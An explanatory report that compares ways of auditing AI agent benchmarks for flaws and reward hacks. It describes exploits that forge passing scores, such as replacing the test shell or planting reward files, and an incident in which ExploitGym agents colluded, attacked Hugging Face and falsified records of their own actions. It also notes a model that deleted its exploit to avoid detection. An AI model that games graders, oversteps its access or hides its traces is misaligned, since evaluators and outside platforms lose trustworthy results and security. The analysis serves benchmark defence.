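The static audit used the revised OSWorld-Verified, so the versions in that row may differ. Otherwise, the two sets of results are compatible, because Auto Benchmark Audit tests whether a competent developer could pass each task from its instruction, while BenchJack tests whether an agent could pass without doing the work. Wang and colleagues did not test whether models attempt these exploits during normal evaluations.

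### Patching and auditing again

A coding agent's patches for the ten benchmarks stopped almost all the original exploits, but the results were much less reassuring when BenchJack audited the patched versions.

| Benchmark | Passed before the patch | Passed after the patch and a new audit | How the new exploit worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 of 812 (6%) | It listed many possible short answers |
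| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 of 369 (8%) | It waited briefly, then declared the task impossible |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 of 903 (15%) | It replaced programs that the checking scripts use |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 of 731 (23%) | It hid a test configuration file in a subfolder or replaced Python |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | It altered a library that the grader shares |
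| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 of 500 (80%) | It put the forging code in an ordinary project file |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 of 88 (90%) | It padded its files to exceed the clean-up script's size limits |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 of 241 (95%) | It replaced the shell that runs the tests |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 of 75 (99%) | It matched the test rows to public data |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 (100%) | It left a reward file in advance |

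Only the first four benchmarks had their hack rate cut by more than half. Checking that an old exploit no longer works is therefore a poor test of a repair. (The Terminal-Bench results cover 241 tasks, apparently from a larger version than the usual 89.)

SWE-bench Pro received the strongest set of patches. Its new harness cuts off the network by default, makes the grader's working folder read-only and interprets the test logs outside the container. The new exploits still passed 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) but none of the 465 tasks in projects that use other languages, for an overall rate of 23%.

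Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of patching and auditing on the four benchmarks where one round had worked best. The hack rate fell in every round, reaching 0% on WebArena and OSWorld and ending below 10% on AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. They had selected these benchmarks for their sounder designs, so the result is not evidence that repeated patching would fix FrontierSWE or Terminal-Bench.

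A low hack rate also doesn't show that a benchmark still accepts correct work, and the researchers did not report honest agents' scores before and after the patches. Some of the OSWorld patches could cause correct work to fail. The new harness scores any task whose expected answer comes from the agent's own virtual machine as zero, however well the agent does it. It also rejects an agent that correctly recognises an impossible task straight away, because it requires several other actions first.

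A rate of 0% means only that BenchJack found no exploit, so one may still exist. In the first audit of AgentBench, BenchJack passed none of the operating-system tasks. After the patch, it passed 135 of them by replacing programs that the checking scripts call. Those scripts were probably just as exposed during the first audit, but BenchJack didn't find a way to exploit them.

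## What each taxonomy covers and leaves out

Auto Benchmark Audit and BenchJack can reach very different verdicts on the same benchmark because they look for different kinds of flaw. The table compares five documents across 18 types of flaw, using three labels:

- Named: the document has an item or category that describes the flaw.
- Implied: a broader item covers the flaw without describing it.
- Absent: nothing in the document would direct a reviewer to the flaw.

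The V1 to V8 column includes the Agent-Eval Checklist. The COBA column follows the four components and the example faults in *AgentSuite*. These are broad, so the entries in that column are less certain than the others.

| Type of flaw | ABC | V1 to V8 | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit | COBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can change the grader or its result | Implied (T.5, T.10) | Named (V1, V7) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
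| The grader runs the agent's text as code | Implied (T.10) | Named (V3) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The agent has permissions it does not need | Absent | Named (V8) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The agent can reach the reference answer | Named (T.5) | Named (V2) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The agent's text can steer a judging model | Named (O.c.2) | Named (V4) | Absent | Implied | Implied |
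| The grader accepts wrong or empty work | Named (O.b to O.g) | Named (V5, V6) | Implied | Named | Implied |
| The grader rejects correct work | Named (O.a.1–2) | Implied (S4) | Named | Named | Implied |
| The reference answer is wrong | Named (T.7) | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| The instruction is incomplete or contradictory | Implied (T.8, O.h.1) | Absent | Named | Named | Named |
| The environment lacks something the task needs | Named (T.1–T.3) | Absent | Named | Named | Implied |
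| A tool reports an effect it did not have | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named |
| The environment changes after release | Named (T.6) | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Separate runs can affect each other | Implied (T.4) | Implied (V8) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The evaluator does not disclose the run settings | Implied (reporting items) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The model memorised the tasks in training | Named (reporting items) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
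| The tasks are out of date | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The tasks do not represent the claimed ability | Implied (reporting items) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The model recognises the test | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The rows differ in size, and another reviewer could split them differently, so the number of "named" entries in a column does not measure quality. ABC and the Agent-Eval Checklist complement each other well. Together they name or imply every type of flaw except outdated tasks, tools that report false effects, and models that recognise the test.

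BenchGuard is marked "absent" for answers that the agent can reach because it has no category for them, but one of the 12 defects it found in ScienceAgentBench was test-data contamination. Tu and colleagues classify that defect as an error in the reference solution. It was the hardest of the 12 to find, and only one of the five auditing models identified it, even with the agents' programs to read.

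### Security flaws and honest mistakes

V1 to V8 include the first six types in the table and no others, while BenchGuard includes only types further down. This suggests that V1 to V8 cover false passes by an agent seeking a higher score, and that BenchGuard covers mistakes by benchmark authors, many of which cause false fails.

Most of BenchGuard's findings on BIXBench concern flaws that can make correct work fail. Its five auditing models produced 383 findings, of which 209 concerned information missing from the instruction. Another 79 concerned graders that reject valid alternatives, mishandle valid formats or ignore random variation. Together, these four subcategories account for 75% of the findings. The rest fall under subcategories such as wrong numerical tolerance, where the flaw can fail correct work or pass incorrect work. No subcategory covers only false passes. Many of the findings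 are duplicates or unconfirmed, so these shares reflect what the auditing models flag rather than how common each flaw is.

The 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench include a wrong save path, a mismatch between singular and plural names, and a confusion of the correlation coefficient *r* with *R*². None of these depends on the agent trying to cheat.

The description is only partly right for V1 to V8. All eight classes concern inflated scores. Checklist item S4, on commas, currency symbols and units, comes closest to an exception because it also keeps correct answers from being marked wrong. But an agent can get a false pass in these classes without seeking a higher score. A null agent exposes a V6 flaw by doing nothing, and an honest agent benefits from a weak test whenever the test misses a mistake in its program.

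V6 covers more honest errors under the taxonomy's definition than under the wording in the prompt for BenchJack's scanning stage. In the taxonomy, V6 applies when a grader checks an easier property than completion of the task, which includes an incomplete test suite. The prompt describes V6 as "Scoring paths that skip checks or default to pass." An incomplete test suite runs every check it has, so a model following the prompt could reasonably not flag one. BenchJack's 219 findings may therefore include fewer weak tests than they would have under the taxonomy's definition.

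None of the five documents describes an agent causing a false fail. For example, if one agent crashes a service that another needs, the second may fail a task it could have done. An evaluator following ABC would notice the outage, but ABC's items treat outages as accidents.

### One flaw, several labels

Zhu and colleagues introduce the null agent's 38% score on τ-bench as a failure of task validity, because the agent succeeds without knowing any ticketing rules. The Agent-Eval Checklist classifies the same result as an evaluation-logic flaw (V6), because item L3 puts any task that a null agent can pass in that category.

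The two labels reflect different views of what the task is. Suppose a customer asks for a refund that the policy forbids. If the task is to leave the database unchanged, the null agent completed it without the ability being tested, so task validity fails. If the task is to look up the booking and refuse, the null agent did not complete it, and the grader was wrong to report success. Choosing between the labels would require checking τ-bench's instructions and grader to see which task is intended. Auto Benchmark Audit would put the flaw on its evaluation axis, which includes graders that accept trivially wrong outputs. BenchGuard has no obvious category for it, because it leaves interactive tool-use benchmarks to future work.

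The answers KernelBench leaves in GPU memory also fit more than one category. Zhu and colleagues use them to illustrate T.4, which covers clearing old data between tasks. A reviewer using V1 to V8 would more likely choose V2, because the agent can reach the answer. The labels suggest different repairs, clearing the memory for T.4 and preventing the agent's program from reading it for V2.

BenchJack (Wang and colleagues) cites OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence of tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but OpenAI's post describes tests that reject correct solutions. A reader who relied on BenchJack would conclude that the flaws had inflated scores, when in fact they had mostly lowered them.

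### Run settings that nobody disclosed

Two evaluators can get different scores for the same model on a flawless benchmark if they use different scaffolds, time limits or numbers of attempts. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reported SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they could not tell which one to cite.

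They then scored twelve benchmark papers on five fields, giving 0 for no disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full. Eight of the papers introduced agent benchmarks, and four introduced static ones such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Field | What the paper should state | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset of tasks, version of the grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
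| Harness | Scaffold, tools, stopping rule, exact environment | 0.44 | Does not apply |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Number of failures by cause | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent benchmark paper gave the cost of running the model, and none identified its environment by a digest, a fingerprint computed from the environment's contents. Several instead gave a tag, a name that the maintainers can later attach to different contents. Someone who follows the same instructions a year later may unknowingly run a different environment.

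The gap between the averages for agent and static benchmarks comes from the fields for identity, cost and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which does not apply to static benchmarks, pulls down the agent average. This is inconsistent with their own figures, because the average without that field would be 0.36.

Inconsistent scoring also explains part of the gap in cost scores. The paper for MBPP, a static programming benchmark, received full marks for reporting the computing power and emissions of training. The SWE-bench paper also reported training time but received 0 because it left out the cost of running the models. If MBPP had also received 0, the static average would have fallen to 0.59. One person did all the scoring, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three entries, so the missing costs and digests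 are firmer findings than the exact averages.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they score disclosure, not correctness, so a benchmark can score well and still be invalid. AgentBench scored highest of the eight agent benchmarks, with 0.70, yet a single answer can make its grader pass every later database task. Moghadasi and Ghaderi also leave out contamination. They think contamination explains how high scores are, while missing settings explain why scores for the same model differ.

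ABC is the only one of the five documents in the coverage table that covers reporting, but its 13 reporting items apply to the benchmark, not to each later use of it. A company can take a benchmark that satisfies all 13, run it with its own scaffold, and publish only a percentage.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes closing this gap with a disclosure card for each submission, covering details such as network access, step limits, retry rules, memory and how the scaffold shortens long contexts. Without these details, readers cannot easily separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, so they recommend having the harness record these settings automatically, and they supply short patches that do this for two open-source agents.

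### Tasks that go stale

A task that was sound on release can deteriorate. Its environment can change, as the websites in OSWorld did. Its answer can end up online or in training data. The problem can stop mattering, for example when a security task targets software that nobody runs any more.

Only the last of these is missing from all five documents in the table. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, which covers a narrower group of benchmarks, does list stale or leaked tasks as a source of error.

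The problem is worst in computer security. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data had become obsolete within two years. They expect the same to happen to two security benchmarks, Cybench, with its 40 challenges, and CyberGym, with its 1,507 vulnerabilities. As developers fix the vulnerabilities and publish details, models can learn the answers, and the tests lack new kinds of vulnerability.

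Abdelnabi and colleagues propose treating a benchmark like a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people buy different things. This conflicts with ABC's item T.6, which requires authors to freeze the set-up at release. A frozen benchmark lets readers compare a 2026 model with a 2024 model on identical tasks, while an updated one better reflects current threats. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a changing set of recent tasks. Agents could generate the new tasks, but these may then favour models that share the generating agent's biases. The paper illustrates these proposals with a fictional benchmark instead of an experiment.

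*Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which examines Terminal-Bench, points out that an audit can also go out of date, because tasks that rely on live services can become easier or harder afterward. Its procedure uses separate agents to gather evidence, audit the task and verify the result, because auditing alone did not reliably detect these changes in pilot runs. The verifying agent reruns the reference solution and checks whether the proposed repair fixes the underlying defect.

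### Whether the tasks represent the claimed ability

Task validity applies to one task at a time, so a benchmark whose tasks are all valid can still support a misleading claim. SWE-bench Verified, for example, covers only Python. Suppose half of a company's bugs are in Python and half in Java, and an agent can fix 80% of the Python bugs and 40% of the Java ones. The agent would score 80% on a Python benchmark with valid tasks and no grading errors, but it would fix only 60% of the company's bugs.

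ABC's reporting items call for a clear account of what the benchmark measures, which helps readers notice a mismatch between the tasks and the work they are meant to represent. They do not require evidence that the mix of tasks resembles that work. The other four documents take the tasks as given, so they do not address which tasks are missing.

According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, nearly all security benchmarks test either whether an agent can attack systems or whether the agent itself resists manipulation. No existing benchmark tests both whether an agent is effective at security work and whether it is safe to deploy, though a buyer would need to know both. Abdelnabi and colleagues also object to reporting only an average, because an agent that usually writes secure code may occasionally write dangerous code. They recommend running tests repeatedly and publishing the worst result and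 the frequency of serious failures.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* offers a partial remedy, a "validity card" that shows which claims a benchmark's scores support. A program fills in the card by applying fixed rules to test results, and adding a benchmark took 111 to 196 lines of code. The strength of the evidence behind the cards varies by benchmark. For ComtradeBench, the researchers tested directly whether the model or its scaffold made the decisions. For τ-bench, they relied on differences between scaffolds, and for BFCL, they did not examine the scaffold. A card can help readers avoid crediting the model with the scaffold's work, but it can't show that the tasks resemble a particular job.

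### Models that recognise the test

Abdelnabi and colleagues cite a case from BrowseComp in which agents that had processed about 30 million tokens began to recognise that they were being tested, then searched online for the benchmark's specification. If such an agent finds the answers, a reviewer can record a V2 flaw. None of the five documents covers the recognition itself, which can matter even if the agent finds nothing.

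A benchmark score is useful for predicting how a model will behave elsewhere. A model that recognises it is being tested may try harder, follow rules more closely or look for a grader to deceive. Its score could then predict ordinary use poorly, even if it accurately records what happened in the run. An auditor who inspects only the task files would miss this problem, because every part of the task might be sound.

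General knowledge of how benchmarks work could have a milder effect. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize that models trained on the usual formats of security challenges do better on challenges they have never seen.

One proposed safeguard is to plant canaries, hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to read. If a canary appears in an agent's output, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and the evaluator should distrust the score. Canaries can't reveal whether a model has recognized the benchmark, because it can do so from the style of the instructions alone.

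### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program and retrieve a secret string, or flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

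The trouble usually began with agents whose tasks were impossible because the vulnerability could not be exploited. Agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could then produce the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the flags alone would have been enough.

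The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that this was the most common motive in their reasoning. Some agents instead sought solutions to specific tasks, or credentials and shared infrastructure.

| Part of the incident | Closest categories | What remains outside them |
|---|---|---|
| Some tasks were impossible | ABC T.8; BenchGuard's infeasible tasks | The impossible tasks led agents to cheat |
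| Agents could generate the flags themselves | V2 | No stored answer had leaked |
| The scorer accepted a flag however the agent had obtained it | V6 | Little |
| Agents communicated through a shared package service | V8; ABC T.4 | The tasks needed the service |
| Agents tried to alter records of their own actions | V7 | The scorer did not rely on those records |
| Agents attacked an outside platform | V8 | Harm to people with no part in the evaluation |

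V8 is an imperfect fit for the communication between agents because it covers permissions that a task does not require, and the agents needed only the basic access for installing packages to communicate. Removing unnecessary permissions would not have been enough to prevent this, because the service did not keep its users' activity separate. ABC's T.4 requires a clean state before each new task, but agents running at the same time could still exchange messages.

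All five documents also assume that an agent is trying to pass its own task. But some of these agents risked failing, or deliberately ended their runs, to gather information for the others. This cooperation also makes estimates of a score's uncertainty less reliable, because evaluators normally calculate them as if runs were independent.

The altered records matter for audits as well as scores, because an auditor who searches transcripts for cheating relies on evidence that the agent may be able to change. More than 7% of the transcripts in the investigators' dataset contained false tool outputs that agents had deliberately created, although all the ones the investigators saw were small tests. V7 describes this problem for graders, and a reviewer could also ask whether the agent can change the auditor's logs.

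METR's account mainly covers 7 to 13 July, and the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside their remit. The incident therefore shows which kinds of flaw can occur together, but not how much each one contributed.

### Exploits that V1 to V8 may not cover

The eight classes (V1 to V8) cover every case that Wang and colleagues reviewed, but those cases did not include the exploits in TRACE, a benchmark by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) for detecting reward hacks in programming environments. The BenchJack paper cites TRACE only as evidence that detection is unreliable and does not match TRACE's exploit categories to the eight classes. The claim of complete coverage therefore does not extend to TRACE's exploits.

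BenchJack's classes don't fully cover an example from the paper's own introduction. Anthropic reported that a version of Claude Mythos ran an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection. The exploit could belong to any of several classes, depending on the flaw it used, but the deletion fits none of the taxonomy's classes. It affects whether anyone notices the false pass, not whether the grader awards it.

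### The case for a narrow scope

Many of these omissions are deliberate. Wang and colleagues accept only exploits that could occur in a normal evaluation, so memorised answers and changes to the scaffold do not count. Their main argument is that findings are hard to verify but scores are easy, so a high score without any real work is convincing evidence of a flaw. No comparable test exists for whether a set of tasks represents software engineering.

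The other tools leave things out for similar reasons. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues exclude subjective grading because their auditor needs a verifiable answer to compare with the grader. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted a form that a reader could complete in about an hour per paper without running a model. They argue that judging whether an experiment was well designed is a separate job.

It makes sense to keep a checklist narrow, because one that covered everything would contain many questions that two reviewers would answer differently. But a narrow audit can mislead readers who see that a benchmark has passed and assume that someone has also checked for the flaws the audit leaves out.

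## How to judge whether a flaw taxonomy is complete

People can mean three different things when they call a flaw taxonomy complete:

- Complete by definition: every possible flaw belongs to at least one category.
- Complete for known cases: every flaw that anyone has reported so far belongs to at least one category.
- Complete in use: a reviewer who works through a checklist built on the categories will find every flaw in a given benchmark.

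A taxonomy that is complete by definition is also complete for known cases, but it may be of no use to a reviewer. For example, the categories "flaws in the grader" and "all other flaws" cover every possible flaw but don't help a reviewer find any. The three kinds of completeness also require different evidence. Logic alone can establish completeness by definition, while completeness for known cases requires a collection of incidents, and completeness in use requires a benchmark whose flaws are already known.

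### ABC's two conditions and the items beneath them

ABC's top level is complete by definition, at least for wrong verdicts. As before, *C* means the agent has the target capability, *S* means it completed the task, and *R* means the grader reports success. A single run has eight possible combinations of these.

| *C* | *S* | *R* | Verdict on the capability | Condition that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
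| Yes | Yes | Yes | Right | None |
| No | No | No | Right | None |
| Yes | Yes | No | False fail | Outcome validity |
| Yes | No | No | False fail | Task validity |
| No | No | Yes | False pass | Outcome validity |
| No | Yes | Yes | False pass | Task validity |
| Yes | No | Yes | Right by luck | Both |
| No | Yes | No | Right by luck | Both |

A verdict is wrong when *C* and *R* differ. Since *S* can only be true or false, it agrees with one of them and differs from the other. Every wrong verdict therefore breaks exactly one of the two conditions, even if agents invent new exploits. The argument depends on reviewers agreeing on what the task is, and the forbidden refunds in τ-bench show that they may not. It also doesn't cover benchmarks that give the right verdict on every run but contain outdated tasks.

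The 30 items beneath the two conditions have no such guarantee of completeness, because Zhu and colleagues could include only problems that somebody had already seen or thought of. For example, no item covers whether tools do what they report, so a reviewer could answer every question correctly and still miss a booking tool that confirms flights without recording them. The scoring form's last task-validity item, on vulnerabilities in general, does not solve this because it only restates the goal.

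BenchGuard's four categories cover every flaw in a task only if the task consists solely of an instruction, a reference solution, an evaluation script and an environment. A separate harness collects the score, so a reward file that the agent can overwrite has no obvious category.

### Testing the categories on the cases that produced them

Wang and colleagues claim completeness only for the known reward hacks they reviewed. They derived the categories from these same cases, so a perfect fit was almost certain. If a case had not fitted, they would presumably have widened a category or added another. That is a sensible way to build a taxonomy, but testing its completeness requires cases that were not used to build it.

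The BenchJack audit of ten benchmarks is a weak test of whether the eight-class taxonomy is complete. All 219 reported flaws have a class, but BenchJack scans for the eight classes in turn, so a flaw of a ninth kind has no obvious place in the record. The working exploits are somewhat better evidence, because when building them BenchJack tries to raise the score by any permitted means, and all ten exploits fitted the existing classes. But it starts from the scan's findings, so it is more likely to pursue the kinds of flaw already in the taxonomy.

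The Berkeley group's list also grew from seven patterns in its April 2026 audit to eight classes in its May paper. The change shows that the researchers had not yet settled on a stable set. It doesn't prove that the April list had a gap, because the extra class could be a finer division of an old one rather than a new kind of flaw.

The two audits give clearer evidence of how complete a taxonomy is in practice. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the April exploit passed 73% of the tasks in OSWorld and the May exploit passed all 369. Unless the benchmark changed in between, about 100 tasks were open to an exploit that the same team had not found a month earlier.

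### When to stop adding categories

*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) lists conditions for deciding when a taxonomy is finished. It defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two possible values that are mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive, so every object has exactly one value in each dimension. The basic objective condition is that the taxonomy meets this definition, and researchers can choose from eight other objective conditions. Under the five subjective conditions, a useful taxonomy must also be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

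The table applies the definition and the subjective conditions to V1 to V8, treated as a taxonomy with one dimension.

| Condition | What it requires | V1 to V8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually exclusive | No flaw has two values in one dimension | Fails: the SWE-bench Verified exploit is V7 in one table and V1 in an appendix |
| Collectively exhaustive | Every flaw has a value | Holds for the cases reviewed; unproven for others |
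| Concise | Few enough categories to understand and apply | Holds |
| Robust | Enough categories to tell different flaws apart | Doubtful for V6, which includes both incomplete tests and graders that never read the answer |
| Comprehensive | Every known object fits, or every relevant dimension is present | Holds for the cases reviewed; an agent that deletes the traces of its exploit does something no class describes |
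| Extendible | New categories can join when new objects appear | Holds |
| Explanatory | A category tells the reader something useful about its members | Holds: most classes point to a repair |

The rounds used to build a taxonomy should also continue until at least one produces no changes. V1 to V8 had just gained a class when the rounds stopped, so by that standard they needed another round with new incidents.

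Nickerson and colleagues regard the subjective conditions as necessary but not sufficient. They also reject a single best taxonomy, because the right set of categories depends on the purpose and may change over time. A researcher should therefore state the purpose first and derive the categories from it. The purpose also affects what counts as a gap. V1 to V8 exist to describe reward hacking, so a reward hack that fits no class would be an omission, whereas the lack of a class for graders that reject correct work is a limit of scope.

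Taxonomies are often developed unsystematically. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business, and 30 of them did not identify the method used. Wang and colleagues at least explain where their classes came from, so readers can see what an independent test would require.

### Overlapping classes

Of the two labels for the SWE-bench Verified exploit, V1 describes where the checks run and V7 describes what the grader relies on. Based on Nickerson and colleagues' definition, a possible remedy is to make these separate dimensions, as the following table does for three exploits from earlier sections.

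| Exploit | Where the checks run | What the grader accepts from the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: a configuration file changes the test results | In the same process as the agent's code | A verdict |
| FrontierSWE: the agent leaves a reward file in advance | In the same environment | A verdict |
| OSWorld: the grader passes a list of applications to `eval` | On a separate machine | Text that it runs as code |

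Each exploit now has one value in each column, so two reviewers have less reason to disagree. The table also separates two repairs: moving the checks and changing what the grader accepts. However, the scheme is more complicated, since three values in each dimension already give nine combinations, some of which may never occur.

Overlap does little harm if a benchmark team only wants to find flaws, because either label would lead a reviewer to the exploit. But it can distort a count of flaws. If one reviewer records the exploit as V1 and another as V7, their lists appear to contain two flaws, and any estimate based on the lists will be wrong.

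### The one-fix test

BenchGuard's one-fix and split tests let auditors count flaws by the repairs they need, without first agreeing on their categories. In one BixBench question, the instruction did not say how to correct for differences between batches of samples. The reference solution wrongly treated the gene FAM138A as protein-coding. The expected answer was also wrong because the analysis had left out the batches and a further statistical adjustment. Tu and colleagues count three issues because an author could, for example, correct the gene's label without settling how to handle the batches. Of the 17 questions that the experts revised, 12 had one issue, three had two, and two had three.

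The number of defects an auditor counts depends on what they accept as a repair. On SWE-bench Verified, deleting configuration files stops the published exploit but not the later one that hides its code in an ordinary project file. An auditor who accepts that repair would count two defects. Moving the checks beyond the agent's reach would stop both exploits, so an auditor who has that repair in mind would count one. Auditors who want to compare lists should agree beforehand on what counts as a repair, preferably one that removes the cause rather than one that blocks a single route.

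### Estimating how many flaws an audit missed

Two auditors can estimate how many flaws they have missed in a benchmark by examining it separately and comparing lists. The larger the share of flaws that appears on both lists, the fewer probably remain unfound. Biologists use the same reasoning, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

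Let *N* be the unknown number of flaws, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers that the two auditors found, and *m* the number that both found. If the second auditor is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first one did, the second auditor's share of the first list should be about the same as the share of all flaws:

*m* / *n*₁ ≈ *n*₂ / *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture models since the 1990s. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* (1998) credits Eick and colleagues with the idea of applying them to design inspections, in which people read a document and list its defects. An estimate of the remaining defects can help a team decide whether to inspect the document again, and a benchmark team has to make the same decision before release.

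For example, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited Terminal-Bench 2 and reported 24 findings. The list compiled from the maintainers' fixes has 21 issues, and 14 of these strictly match findings from the audit. The formula gives an estimate of 21 × 24 / 14 = 36 flaws in total. The two lists together contain 21 + 24 − 14 = 31 different flaws, so about five would be on neither list.

Some of the ten unmatched findings are probably false alarms. On tasks that the maintainers had left alone, human reviewers judged 8 of 11 findings correct. If the rate is similar here, about seven of the ten are real, which leaves 21 real findings and gives an estimate of 31.5.

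The next step is to check which tasks the lists cover. The audit reported at least 15 findings on 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Those findings cannot be among the 24, because 17 of the 24 at least partly match one of the maintainers' issues, which leaves room for only seven others. The 24 findings must therefore concern tasks that the maintainers changed, so the estimate of 36 applies to at most 22 of the 89 tasks.

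One of the 21 issues also may not belong on the maintainers' list. The audit found that the tests for a task about removing scripts from web pages download attack examples from GitHub, but according to the researchers' own table, the maintainers' changes did not address this.

The result changes with each of these choices:

| Assumption | *n*₁ | *n*₂ | *m* | Estimated total | Already found | Still missed |
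|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 findings are real | 21 | 24 | 14 | 36.0 | 31 | 5.0 |
| Only 21 findings are real | 21 | 21 | 14 | 31.5 | 28 | 3.5 |
| All 24 are real, and partial matches count | 21 | 24 | 17 | 29.6 | 28 | 1.6 |
| All 24 are real, without the doubtful issue on the maintainers' list | 20 | 24 | 13 | 36.9 | 31 | 5.9 |
| All 89 tasks: 21 real findings, plus the 8 that reviewers confirmed elsewhere | 21 | 29 | 14 | 43.5 | 36 | 7.5 |

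These figures illustrate the method and do not measure Terminal-Bench 2. The assumption behind the formula is more open to doubt than the arithmetic.

### A check against a known total

BixBench can be used to test the estimate because the experts' revisions give a fixed list of 24 issues. An evaluator can estimate the total using only the issues the auditing models found, then compare that estimate with 24.

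Tu and colleagues' five models exactly matched 11, 9, 12, 13 and 8 of the 24 issues. The published counts imply that the ten possible pairs of models share 58 to 61 matches in total, whereas independent auditors with the same success rates would share about 46. Pooled over the ten pairs, the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of only 18 or 19 issues. Even someone who didn't know the true total could tell that this is too low, because the five models together found 20.

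The models overlooked many of the same issues. Four of the 24 issues were missed by all five models, compared with about 1.2 expected if each had missed issues independently.

With more than two auditors, an evaluator can use better formulas based on the flaws that few auditors found. Let *D* be the number of different flaws found, *f*₁ the number that exactly one auditor found and *f*₂ the number that exactly two found. The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is

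*D* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂).

On BixBench, *D* is 20, *f*₁ is 5 and *f*₂ is 4, so the estimate is 20 + 25/8, or about 23.1.

Software-inspection researchers favour another formula for this situation. To give a more objective basis for deciding whether an inspection can stop, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, recommend a model in which some defects are easier to find than others, with an estimator called the jackknife. In its simplest form, the jackknife estimate for *k* auditors is *D* + *f*₁ × (*k* − 1)/*k*, where *D* is the number of distinct flaws found and *f*₁ is the number found by only one auditor. Here that is 20 + 5 × 4/5 = 24, which is the right total.

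The exact match is partly luck, and 21 of the 24 issues were of one kind, information missing from the instruction. By contrast, *Robust estimations of fault content with capture–recapture and detection profile estimators* notes that several empirical studies of software inspection found capture-recapture estimates neither accurate nor robust. Briand and colleagues tried to correct their estimates using the errors from other inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which their data confirmed. A benchmark team should therefore not expect a correction factor worked out on BixBench to hold for a web benchmark.

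### Estimating how many categories are missing

The same approach works for categories, with incidents in place of auditors. People must group similar incidents and then name the groups, without seeing V1 to V8.

Suppose 60 incidents fall into eight categories. Two categories contain one incident each, one contains two, and the other five contain the remaining 56. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will need a new category is *f*₁/*n*, where *f*₁ is the number of categories with a single incident and *n* is the number of incidents. Here it is 2/60, or 3.3%.

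If an incident chosen at random from the 60 had been the last to arrive, it would have needed a new category only if no other incident shared its category. Two of the 60 incidents meet that condition.

If each of the next 30 incidents had a 3.3% chance of revealing a new category, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − (58/60)³⁰, or about 64%.

Chao1 estimates the number of categories as 8 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 10, so two would still be missing. The formula comes from a mathematical inequality. If the incidents in each category arrive at random and at a steady rate, the expected numbers of categories with no incidents, one and two satisfy

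*f*₁² ≤ 2 × *f*₀ × *f*₂.

Rearranging gives a minimum for *f*₀, the number of categories with no incidents yet. Chao1 adds this minimum to the number of categories already seen, so the true total may well be higher.

BenchJack's results illustrate the difference. Its ten benchmarks have 14 labels for major flaws, from six classes. Two classes appear once and two appear twice, so the Chao1 estimate is 6 + 4/4 = 7 classes. But the taxonomy already has eight, and the two that don't appear, V4 and V8, could still be major flaws in some other benchmark.

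Both estimates are also fragile when the counts are small:

| Sorting | Chance that the next incident is new | Estimated number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.3% | 10 |
| One more incident arrives and joins a category that had one | 1.6% | 8.25 |
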